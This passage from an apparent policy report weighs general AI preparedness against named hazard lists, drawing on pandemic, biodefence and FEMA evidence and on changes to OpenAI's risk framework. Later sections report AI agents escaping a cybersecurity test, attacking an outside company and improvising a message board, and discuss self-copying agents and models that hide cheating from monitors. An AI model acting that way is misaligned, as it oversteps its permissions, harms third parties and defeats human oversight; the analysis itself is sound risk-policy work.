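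Gruetzemacher also shows how general preparation can make a specialised response possible. Shutting down networks or power to stop an agent could hurt many people, and leaders who expected that might delay too long. They would be more willing to order a shutdown if they knew the country could keep supplying food, medicines and essential electricity.

The first premise is therefore partly true for AI. A government can share its reporting channels, command arrangements, drills and recovery plans across hazards, and would waste money by building them separately. But these shared arrangements may not include the means of stopping a particular harm. The third premise has the same limit, because a well-run response team facing an entirely new hazard would still have to find or invent the specialised means of stopping it.

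### Why general capacity struggles for money

"Resilience" can describe almost anything, so a finance ministry will struggle to tell what it is buying or notice when it gets nothing. Politicians also have little reason to pay to prepare for a disaster they can't picture. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there's a problem* points out that policymakers tend to neglect complex, emerging, technical or chronic issues, and global catastrophic risk has all four traits.

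Money for general resilience can also end up going to familiar hazards. Boyd and Wilson (2025) praised a draft New Zealand government briefing on long-term resilience for its emphasis on anticipating problems, but found that it concentrated on familiar local natural hazards and excluded global catastrophes such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

Supporters of general preparedness can answer the criticism that it is vague by defining each capacity as a task with a standard. A government might require its AI response team to reach every major developer within an hour, decide within six hours whether to request a halt, and keep working for a week without normal communications. An outside examiner could run an unannounced drill using a scenario the team had never seen. If the team failed, the government would know what it needed to fix.

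This does less to address the lack of money. A ministry can measure a capacity precisely and still cut it after several quiet years, and naming a threat may be a better way to secure public money. Public health officials have tried to gain some of the political advantages of naming a threat without pretending to know what the next one will be.

### Disease X and the MERS vaccines

In 2018 the World Health Organization added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown pathogen, to its list of priority diseases for research. Listing it with Ebola and Lassa fever lets officials assign work to it. That work has to be useful for many pathogens. For example, scientists can develop methods for making vaccines that they can quickly adapt, but they can't tell from the label what to put in the vaccine.

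In 2024 the WHO gave more attention to whole families of pathogens. More than 200 scientists had assessed 28 families of viruses and a core group of bacteria, together containing 1,652 pathogens. Under this approach, researchers study *prototype pathogens*, representative members of a family, to develop knowledge and tools they may be able to adapt to other members. This gives them a starting point if a dangerous new relative appears.

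COVID-19 had already shown how preparing for an unnamed harm could work. After doctors identified Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) in 2012, researchers began developing vaccines against the coronavirus that causes it. They concentrated on the spike, the protein the virus uses to enter human cells. The spike changes shape during entry, and a vaccine works better if it trains the immune system to recognise the earlier shape. In 2017 a team in the United States reported that two small changes to the MERS spike would hold it in that shape.

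The virus that causes COVID-19 is also a coronavirus and has a similar spike. Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech made the equivalent two changes in their vaccines. The first volunteer received Moderna's on 16 March 2020, about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. No MERS vaccine had been licensed by then, so the research might have looked like a failure if judged only by its original purpose.

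Work on a named hazard clearly helped here against one that nobody had yet seen. It is harder to say how much the two changes contributed. Moderna's speed also depended on messenger RNA, a general method that lets scientists change a vaccine by changing its genetic instructions. The Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine protected people without the two changes, although its developers also benefited from having tested the same delivery method in a MERS vaccine trial. The world was also fortunate that the new virus came from a family that researchers had studied closely.

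### What a family of AI hazards could be

Viruses in a family often have similar parts because they share an ancestor. AI hazards have no such ancestry, so planners need another way to group them, such as by common features. Stauffer and colleagues looked for common features in hazards that could escalate into global catastrophes, and found that these hazards tended to spread by themselves, cross borders and get past established response systems. They hoped that such features would help governments anticipate hazards not yet on any list.

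A list of common features may still be too broad to guide an engineer. A pandemic and a self-copying AI agent both spread by themselves, but a vaccine would not work against the agent. A family of AI hazards would be more useful if the same countermeasures worked against all of them.

Self-spreading agents could form one such family. The prototype might be an agent that uses stolen passwords to copy itself onto rented computers. The family would also include a criminal's agent, one that escaped from a safety test and one that spread because its owner gave it a careless instruction. They would spread for different reasons, but each needs computing power and a way into other machines. Cloud companies could look for unauthorised copies of all of them, and network owners could cancel stolen passwords. The isolation measures that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face break-in work on the same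 principle.

Treating dangerous information as another family would give planners a joint procedure for handling leaks but not much else. Nobody can reliably recall a pathogen design or a working cyberattack once it has leaked, but the defences against them otherwise have little in common. Software companies can fix the flaw that an attack exploits, while health officials may need to control laboratory materials and develop a vaccine.

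Developers could test a proposed family of hazards before relying on it. One team would build defences against the prototype, and another would secretly build several relatives in a closed environment. If the defences stopped most of the relatives with only small changes, the family would be a sound basis for planning. If they stopped the accidental cases but failed against agents that adapted to them, planners should split the family, much as Gruetzemacher separates accidental from adversarial loss of control. Planners would still need an equivalent of Disease X for hazards that belong to no known family.

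## Whether named hazards crowd out other risks

General preparedness needs money and skilled people, and so does work on biological weapons and cyberattacks. Critics of the short list think that work on the listed hazards leaves too little for everything else. To show that naming hazards does harm in this way, they need to establish four claims:

1. The resource is fixed, at least over the period that matters.
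2. Naming a hazard draws more of the resource to that hazard.
3. The extra comes from work on other risks and not from something unrelated to safety.
4. The loss to that other work does more harm than the extra effort on the named hazard does good.

Work on a named hazard can take some resources from other safety work without taking others. If a government raises its total safety budget to pay for a new biological team, the money does not come from other safety work. If a company staffs such a team with engineers from its advertising business, other safety work loses no staff.

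Displacement may do little damage if there isn't much of it. Let the *displacement rate*, *d*, be the amount that other safety work loses when a programme spends one more pound on the named hazard. Let *v* be the good that a pound does on the named hazard, including any spillover, and *u* the good that it does on other risks. The extra spending does net harm only if *du* is greater than *v*. If other work loses 20p for each extra pound, a pound must do more than five times as much good on other risks as on the named hazard for the extra spending to do net harm. If other work loses the whole pound, a pound only has to do more good on other risks than on the named hazard.

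Whether named hazards crowd out other risks may also depend on the resource involved, since a legislature can quickly approve more money but can't increase the time available.

### Worry

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a *finite pool of worry*, so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. After the 2008 recession, Weber and the psychologist Lorraine Whitmarsh reported that economic trouble had displaced concern about climate change. People expressed more doubt that climate change was real or serious.

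The COVID-19 pandemic offered a cleaner test because it was a frightening new threat that arrived within weeks and had little to do with the climate. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) tracked worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried about it more, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. An earlier poster by the same team, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), described a data set of about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. People who became more worried about COVID-19 also tended to become more worried about climate change, the opposite of what a finite pool of worry would produce. Some people saw the two threats as related, but this explained only part of the pattern.

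*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports surveys of the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, three months into lockdown. People thought climate change just as serious as before on three of four measures. On the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", the average fell very slightly, by 0.10 on a five-point scale (0.09 standard deviations). People also became slightly more likely to accept that climate change was real and caused by humans. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

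Weber and Whitmarsh, who had both reported the effect after the recession, each co-wrote one of these papers and did not find it in the pandemic, which makes the result more credible. But a third of the British sample dropped out between the two surveys, and the questions were about how serious people thought climate change was, which is not quite the same as how much it worried them. Large climate protests and the Australian wildfires also took place between the surveys, and could have raised concern and hidden a fall. Evensen and colleagues found no significant correlation between having heard of these events and how people's views changed.

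They suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. If so, the finding may not carry over to unlisted AI risks. People can keep a decade-old worry when a new one arrives, but few have any settled view of a risk that nobody has explained to them.

Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, analysed nearly 19 million tweets and found that when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher, people posted less about climate change, and with less fear and anger. The yearly total of tweets about climate change fell from about 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021, even though Twitter had gained users and traditional media were covering climate change more in 2021, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022). *Finite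 pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), a study of nearly 24 million tweets, also found that expressions of fear and anxiety declined during COVID-19 surges. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years.

Tweets are better evidence than surveys of what people choose to discuss, but they are a poor measure of how worried people are. If the most anxious users switched to posting about the virus, the remaining climate tweets would sound calmer even though nobody's feelings about the climate had changed. Surveys avoid this problem because everyone answers the same question, although the question may remind people of a worry they would not otherwise have acted on. The surveys are therefore better evidence about worry, and they give little support to the idea that people have a fixed amount of it.

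### Attention

The two camps mostly agree about attention. Evensen and colleagues also collected almost 124 million tweets from the UK. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145% of them in the year to February 2020 and in 0.064% from March to August, a fall of 56%. The busiest month for climate tweets after the pandemic began was still below the quietest month before it. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) found in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* that people in the United States shared 80% less climate content on Facebook as COVID-19 spread in the spring of 2020.

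In the British figures, "Covid" appeared in 1.511% of tweets from March to August, while the share for "climate" fell by 0.081 percentage points, so at most about a twentieth of the new attention can have come from climate change. Climate change still lost far more than a proportional share. If tweets about COVID-19 had displaced every other subject by the same proportion, the climate share would have fallen by only about 1.5%, to 0.143%.

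One explanation is that a new emergency competes for attention mainly with other public causes, and hardly at all with football or birthdays. If so, an AI hazard in the news might take attention from other AI hazards more than from anything else, as the critics fear. Another explanation is that lockdowns stopped the marches and school strikes that people had been tweeting about, in which case limited attention did not cause all of the fall.

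Sisco and colleagues found that tweets and news articles about terrorism and climate change became scarcer during the pandemic, while coverage of the economy and unemployment increased. People could see that a pandemic would lead to job losses. In AI, publicity about cyberattacks might similarly draw attention to how developers guard their models, but it would probably not draw attention to a harm that seems unrelated, such as the slow loss of students' writing skills.

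Attention can also return. Americans shared more climate content again in the autumn of 2020, during record wildfires, before sharing fell back. Risks that cause visible disasters may regain attention this way, but a slow or unfamiliar harm may have no such event to revive interest.

*Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* (2026) describes a third possibility, besides a finite pool of worry and worry spreading from one threat to another. In *rational prioritisation*, people compare several risks and deliberately put the slower ones aside for a while. In April 2020, most people had good reason to read about the virus first. A critic who has shown that attention is limited therefore still has to argue that people used it badly.

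### Extinction headlines and present harms

The best-known dispute about crowding out in AI concerns extinction. Critics say that talk of AI destroying humanity distracts from harms it already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) divides this argument into two steps. First, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, gives technology executives a dominant voice in policy, and turns companies and politicians towards future risks. Second, these effects distract from the harm AI does today.

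Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction causes investment. Funding for generative AI increased nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the alarm. Extra investment could also fund work on both present and future harms. Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned about extreme AI risks, so the paper is not neutral, but its point about missing evidence is sound.

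In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risk from AI distracts people from its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Each participant in a treatment group read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms, and another about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

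Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. On a five-point scale, the extinction headlines raised AI's perceived capability of causing existential harm by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right, the headlines should also have lowered the ratings of immediate harms.

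| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

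The p-values need adjusting because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests, some will appear significant by chance. After adjustment, only the rise in the first row is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level.

The paper's one negative result deserves more attention than its title suggests. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, and the adjusted p-value only just missed the usual cut-off. Critics could reasonably have claimed some support if that had been the only experiment. The third study was larger and did not repeat the result. A 95% confidence interval calculated from its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 runs from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the earlier one looks unlikely. The third study was not an exact repeat, because it asked people to rate every outcome,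 whereas those in the second rated one of each kind.

These experiments leave most of the crowding-out question open because they compare existential risks with present harms, not named hazards with unlisted ones. Bias and misinformation are among the most familiar AI harms, and the questionnaire reminded participants of them. Researchers could not ask about a specific unlisted risk this way without naming it. An open question such as "what else could go wrong?" would be a closer test, much as the fault-tree experiment used a branch for all other problems.

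The experiments also measured individuals, not institutions. A participant could rate every harm as serious without having to choose between them, but an institute that hires a virologist can't spend the same salary on someone else.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once made the distraction argument himself, but now thinks he was wrong about its application to both individual opinions and the coalitions that influence policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI gives his current view some support. Extinction risk received extensive publicity that spring, after an open letter in March called for a pause in AI development and leading researchers and executives signed a statement about extinction in May. The order, issued at the end of October, still covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses.

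Funders also kept supporting work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. In August 2023 it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" also rose after the spring.

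One contrary sign came from the AI Safety Summit that the UK government held in November, where three of the four discussions about risk concerned subjects related to extinction and only one dealt with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers explained that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms.

This evidence is weak because ChatGPT had increased interest in AI as a whole. If total interest doubles, work on bias can grow even while it loses some of its share to work on extinction. Funders of bias work might have given even more in a year without extinction headlines, but nobody can observe what they would have given.

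### The microbiologists and the biodefence money

Changes in spending are better documented than changes in interest. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, the United States raised civilian biodefence spending from $414 million in fiscal year 2001 to an estimated $7.6 billion in 2005. Some of the new research money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

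In March 2005 more than 750 microbiologists protested in an open letter to the director of the NIH, organised by Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, and published in *Science*. They claimed that biodefence had diverted money from research more valuable to public health, citing a count of NIAID grants.

| Subject of grant | 1996 to 2000 | 2001 to January 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
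| Priority bioweapons agents | 33 | 497 | Fifteen times as many |
| Model microbes outside biodefence | 490 | 289 | −41% |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | −27% |

At face value, biodefence gained 464 grants while the other two subjects lost 371. If biodefence caused the whole loss, it displaced about 80 grants in those subjects for every 100 it gained.

Two weeks later, NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) disputed the count on several grounds. The later period was eight months shorter than the earlier one. The signatories had looked at grants reviewed by four expert panels, but 21 panels were reviewing NIAID's bacterial physiology grants in 2000, and 30 by 2004. They had also searched a database in which far more project summaries mention "plague" than describe research on the plague bacterium.

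The unequal periods explain only part of the fall. If NIAID had continued to award grants at the same rate for the missing eight months, the drop would have been 32% instead of 41% for model microbes, and 16% instead of 27% for other disease-causing ones. The missing panels matter more, because a count based on the old panels would show a decline if researchers had started sending their proposals to new ones, even if nobody had lost a grant.

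NIAID's main answer was that the money was additional. The government had already decided to spend it on biodefence research, and if the NIH had not received it, the Department of Defense or the Department of Homeland Security would have. The agency's budget supports this.

| Fiscal year | NIAID biodefence ($ million) | Other NIAID research ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 33 | 1,744 |
| 2002 | 187 | 2,153 |
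| 2003 | 1,162 | 2,445 |
| 2004 | 1,600 | 2,542 |
| 2005 | 1,658 | 2,646 |

Spending outside biodefence grew by 52% in five years, partly because the overall NIH budget doubled. A fairer comparison is with the rest of the NIH after the biodefence money arrived. From 2002 to 2005, research outside biodefence grew by 23% at NIAID and by 17% across the whole NIH. If biodefence had been taking money from other research, the effect should have been greatest at NIAID.

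The microbiologists were still partly right about grants. The number of NIAID research grants outside biodefence fell from 3,478 in 2003 to an estimated 3,280 in 2005. NIAID blamed rising costs and a flattening budget. The average grant did grow 16% in two years, faster than ordinary inflation, so the number of projects could fall even as the budget grew. Losses in a small field, such as the study of harmless model bacteria, might also not show up in the broad totals.

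Both sides had something to gain, since the signatories competed for NIH grants and the agency was defending its own programme. Miller published both sets of figures in *The Scientist* in 2005, in *Biodefense spending by the numbers*, and called the result "certainly not a clear picture". A second protest that March came from 77 of the NIH's own researchers, who avoided blaming biodefence for the shortage of funds, according to The Scientist's *NIH scientists criticize agency*. The agency has the better evidence on whether biodefence took money from NIAID's other research, but its figures can't show whether Congress would have given more to ordinary research if it had not just paid for biodefence.

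NIAID's case is stronger because biodefence research can also help against other diseases. The agency defined biodefence broadly enough to cover more than 50 organisms, including those behind influenza, drug-resistant tuberculosis and food poisoning. Its spending on salmonella research outside its own laboratories rose by 270% from 2000 to 2004, and it attributed much of the increased spending on such food- and water-borne diseases to biodefence money. It also hoped a smallpox drug would work against several families of viruses. In 2005 this was only a forecast, but the MERS vaccine research later showed that work on one disease can help against another.

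A research field can lose scientists as well as money. In its reply, NIAID addressed whether scientists were leaving other fields for biodefence. It said that those who moved would still be adding to knowledge of infectious disease, and that influenza specialists had helped when SARS appeared, but it did not say how many had moved. Congress multiplied the biodefence budget within two years, and training a microbiologist takes much longer, so many of the people who did the new work must have come from other areas of science.

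### FEMA before Hurricane Katrina

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) is a closer parallel to the choice between named hazards and general preparedness. The United States created it in 1979 to combine disaster preparation, response and damage reduction in one agency. In 2003 FEMA became part of the new Department of Homeland Security, which focused mainly on terrorism. The department moved most grants for state and local preparedness to an office with a background in law enforcement, over the objections of FEMA's director, Michael Brown. Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005 and killed more than 1,500 people.

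*A Failure of Initiative* (2006), a House committee's report on the response to Hurricane Katrina, found that most federal preparedness grants to states and cities had to have a terrorism purpose. Alabama officials told the committee that federal funding rules made almost all of the state's training exercises, about 50 a year, involve a terrorist threat, although they considered natural disasters much more likely. New Orleans's head of homeland security, Terry Ebbert, had asked for inexpensive flat-bottomed boats so that police and firefighters could rescue people from floods, but federal officials refused.

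DHS officials replied that the rules allowed more than local governments realised. A city could buy equipment for natural disasters if it would also be useful after a terrorist attack. In the 2004 fiscal year, grants paid for more than $1 billion of such equipment, including $925 million for communications. In July 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, concluded that 30 of the 36 capabilities DHS wanted emergency workers to have would apply to both terrorist and other incidents.

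The auditors' figure makes severe crowding out less plausible, since a city that practises evacuating for a simulated chemical attack also learns something about evacuating before a storm. But the rules for buying equipment can be narrow even when the list of capabilities is general. The boats Ebbert wanted for a flood were cheap, but he could not buy them with the available money because it was reserved for terrorism preparedness. The usual argument assumes a fixed total, so it misses this kind of crowding out, in which the total grows but its conditions prevent people from using it for other risks.

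FEMA also had trouble with money and staff. Brown claimed that the agency's basic operating budget had shrunk by 14.8% since it joined DHS, and that it had lost another $80 million in 2003 and $90 million in 2004. The committee found that FEMA lacked enough trained and experienced people to respond to Katrina. It had lost many senior disaster specialists since 2002, and emergency managers said that its national response teams had too little funding for exercises and equipment.

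Brown had a motive to blame others, because critics held him partly responsible for the response. But he had listed FEMA's most important needs in March 2005, five months before the storm, and several of them became critical problems during it. In April, Dave Liebersbach, the president of the National Emergency Management Association, told Congress that the country would fail if it faced another hurricane season like 2004's in five years. These warnings are more persuasive than explanations offered after the disaster.

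In *Hurricane Katrina* (2006), the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs accused the Bush administration of concentrating on terrorism to the detriment of disaster preparedness, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says to Scrap FEMA*.

A different explanation is that Katrina would have overwhelmed any version of FEMA. The House committee noted that the agency's response was in some respects larger than ever before. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that FEMA never had the resources for a catastrophe on that scale. If so, much of the shortage existed before 2001, and the focus on terrorism can't have caused it. Staff may also have left because of the reorganisation itself. A budget cut doesn't prove that the money went to counter-terrorism.

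The best-supported conclusion is that the focus on terrorism weakened some parts of general preparedness, especially through restrictive grants and the separation of disaster planners from responders. The number of resulting deaths is unknown. NIAID avoided the worst of the problem by defining biodefence broadly enough to fund research on salmonella. The preparedness grants also allowed some overlap, but even a boat for use in floods had to meet a terrorism-related requirement.

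### What a study of AI safety would have to measure

The four claims in the crowding-out argument fare differently for each resource.

| Resource | Is it fixed? | Does a named hazard draw it in? | Does the extra come from other risks? | Does the loss exceed the gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry | Probably not | Yes | Little sign of it | Little loss to weigh |
| Attention | Largely, in the short run | Yes | Partly, though related risks may gain | Unknown |
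| Money | Not after 2001 | Yes | Apparently not at NIAID, disputed at FEMA | Unknown |
| Trained staff | For several years | Probably | Plausible, but nobody counted | Unknown |

The case that named hazards crowd out other risks is therefore strongest for attention and trained staff. Losing staff to named hazards may be a bigger problem for AI safety than it was for microbiology, because the field is smaller and a new biology team needs people who understand both pathogens and language models. Those people could otherwise search for unlisted risks.

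Even where a hazard did crowd out other risks, naming it may not have been the cause. People focused on COVID-19 because it was killing them, and Congress funded biodefence because someone had mailed anthrax, so the events may have mattered much more than any official list. Testing the effect of naming requires an organisation that changed its list without a disaster prompting it. OpenAI did so when it dropped persuasion in 2025, and the EU's Code gave many developers the same four risks at the same time.

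None of the AI research described above tracked money or staff inside a company or safety institute through such a change. A study that did so would have to record staff hours, spending and computing time before and after the change for the named hazard, open-ended risk identification, broad monitoring and general preparedness. It would also need figures for non-safety work to show whether a new biology team had drawn its members from other safety work or from the company's products.

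A comparison with similar organisations would matter as much as the records. Suppose an institute adds a hazard to its list, expands the team working on it from 10 people to 35, and shrinks its team for open-ended work from 10 to 5. The displacement rate would appear to be 5 divided by 25, or 20%. But if similar institutes that left their lists alone expanded the first team from 10 to 15 and the second from 10 to 12, then naming the hazard added only 20 people to the first team and left the second 7 people smaller than it would otherwise have been, a rate of 35%. Any such estimate would be rough, because there are only a dozen or so developers to study.

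Measuring whether the loss exceeded the gain would be even harder. Researchers could use unannounced drills to compare how quickly each organisation's staff noticed unfamiliar problems. They would also have to run drills for the hazards on its list, because a slower response to surprises might be acceptable if the response to a pathogen were much better.

In a cheaper experiment, researchers could give two groups of grant reviewers the same budget and the same proposals, some for work on named hazards and some for open-ended work. One group would first read a typical list of named hazards. If that group gave less to the open-ended proposals than the other group did, reading the list would have changed how it divided a fixed budget, which Hoes and Gilardi's ratings could not show. Researchers could also let both groups ask for a larger budget, to see whether reading the list increased the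 total they requested.

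## Whether AI risks stay stable enough to be named

Even a list that takes nothing from other safety work could go out of date. Critics who expect this to happen rely on three premises:

1. Building safeguards for a named hazard takes a long time.
2. AI systems change so quickly that the path to harm is different by the time the safeguards are ready.
3. Developers cannot revise their lists fast enough to keep up.

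If a threat model stays accurate for *m* months and a safeguard against it takes *b* months to build, the safeguard is fully useful for *m* − *b* months. For example, a safeguard that takes a year to build is fully useful for two years if the threat stays the same for three years, but for only three months if the threat changes after fifteen months.

### Categories, threat models and measures

A risk can change in some respects and stay the same in others, so it helps to separate three kinds of stability.

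*Category stability* means that the same label stays on the list. Cybersecurity was on OpenAI's list in 2023 and was still there in late 2026.

*Threat-model stability* means that a hazard's label still refers to the same kind of attacker or failure, doing the same thing to the same kind of victim. A threat model for cybersecurity might describe a criminal who uses a chatbot to write malware. If a model later attacks a company without anyone asking it to, the label "cybersecurity" still fits, but vetting customers no longer helps.

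*Measure stability* means that a test still separates safe models from dangerous ones. A set of hacking puzzles, for example, does this only as long as safe models fail it and dangerous ones pass.

A label that lasts for years is weak evidence that the risk has stayed the same, because a developer can keep a category stable by making it broad. "Harm involving computers" would never go out of date, but an engineer could not use it to decide what to build.

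### OpenAI's lists from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has published enough versions of its list of risks to show what changes and why. The table compares the two versions of its Preparedness Framework with the document it wrote in May 2026 to comply with European and Californian rules.

| Risk | December 2023 | April 2025 | May 2026 | Main reason for the 2025 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | On the list | Tracked Category | On the list | Policy: OpenAI reworded the thresholds |
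| Biological and chemical weapons | On the list | Tracked Category | On the list | Policy: OpenAI reworded the thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | On the list | Research Category | On the list | Evidence: much of it is classified |
| Persuasion | On the list | Removed | On the list, as harmful manipulation | Policy: OpenAI applied a new definition of severe harm |
| AI self-improvement | Part of "model autonomy" | Tracked Category | No separate item | Evidence: OpenAI judged it a distinct risk |
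| Self-replication and long-range autonomy | Part of "model autonomy" | Research Categories | Closest item is loss of control | Evidence: OpenAI judged the threat models immature |

Persuasion is the clearest case of a change in policy. In 2023 OpenAI defined the High level as a model as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", able to dramatically affect elections. A model at the Critical level could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" when the company stopped testing for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). On the 2023 scale, medium meant that a model's writing was about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece.

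OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Neither reason implies that models had become less persuasive. The company moved persuasion to its misuse investigations, its limits on political campaigning and its Model Spec, a public guide to how its models should behave. Later, in October 2026, it reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including human agency, and said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

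OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list, and it returned on another list within about thirteen months, with no sign that the danger had gone away in between. Some of the work also continued under other names. The 2023 framework included tests for deception and social engineering under persuasion. In 2025, social engineering reappeared under long-range autonomy, and deception under a Research Category called Undermining Safeguards.

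A category can also keep its name while its meaning changes. Under OpenAI's 2023 definition, a model reached Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects", or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal. In 2025 OpenAI changed "all software projects" to many well-defended critical systems. In September 2026 it rated Astra as Critical, describing the model as able to exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. Astra might not have met the "all software projects" part of the 2023 definition, so it could have received a different rating under that version.

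OpenAI's framework explains the changes to persuasion, nuclear weapons and autonomy in a separate box but does not mention the new cyber wording there. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi warns readers not to rely on the framework's list of changes because it is incomplete.

The biology thresholds changed in a similar way. The 2023 version rated a model Critical if it helped "anyone" create a known threat. The 2025 version dropped this criterion and kept a High threshold for models that help people with a basic technical background. Someone comparing ratings over time would need to check which definition applied to each.

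OpenAI did not attribute any of the changes in the table to a danger having receded. The 2025 revision is therefore good evidence that lists of risks are unstable, but not that the risks themselves are. Changes in AI systems had more effect on how OpenAI tested than on which risks it listed. Advances in reasoning had let the company release better models more often, so it wanted automated tests that could keep up with the releases, and slower expert studies to check those tests.

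### The rewrite announced in August 2026

The next revision had more to do with changes in the world. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company thought the document, mostly written in 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI presented the change as part of a wider tightening of standards and not only as a response to the breach.

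The timing supports the critics' premise that developers revise their lists too slowly. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. OpenAI said the first models it launched under that version, o3 and o4-mini, were below High in all three Tracked Categories. Less than a year and a half later, and two weeks after announcing the rewrite, it rated Astra as Critical under the April 2025 definitions. The delay did less harm than it might have because OpenAI had already begun to tighten its controls on Astra.

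OpenAI has kept using the category. In November it gave selected security customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which it had designed to find and attack software weaknesses, and rated the model Critical. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, including 588 flaws that were previously unknown. But Critical is the highest level on the scale, so a model far more capable than Astra or GPT-6 Cyber would get the same rating. The scale can therefore no longer show how quickly the danger is growing.

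OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) organises safeguards by a model's stage of development instead of by hazard. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's employees, and another before release. The safeguards therefore depend less on predicting who will harm whom and how, although reviewers still have to decide what counts as unsafe.

Later that month OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed the industry-wide thresholds based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on *monitorability*, how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes "I will cheat" in its reasoning is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. OpenAI finds that models have become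 harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

A threshold on general capability needs a stable measure, even though it doesn't need a stable list of hazards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If those techniques keep improving, two models built a year apart could have the same perplexity but very different capabilities. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

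### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

OpenAI's lists can be checked against the break-in of July 2026, which the company did not plan. The models that escaped from the cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra* (2026). The Indian Express reports that the agents also improvised a message board on an internal system.

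| Feature of the break-in | December 2023 list | April 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a defended system | Covered by cybersecurity | Covered by cybersecurity |
| Acting without a malicious user | Partly covered by model autonomy | Partly covered by cybersecurity and long-range autonomy |
| Harming an outside company during a test | Not described | Not described |
| Many agents acting together | Not described | Not described, though one item mentions a model colluding with its overseers |

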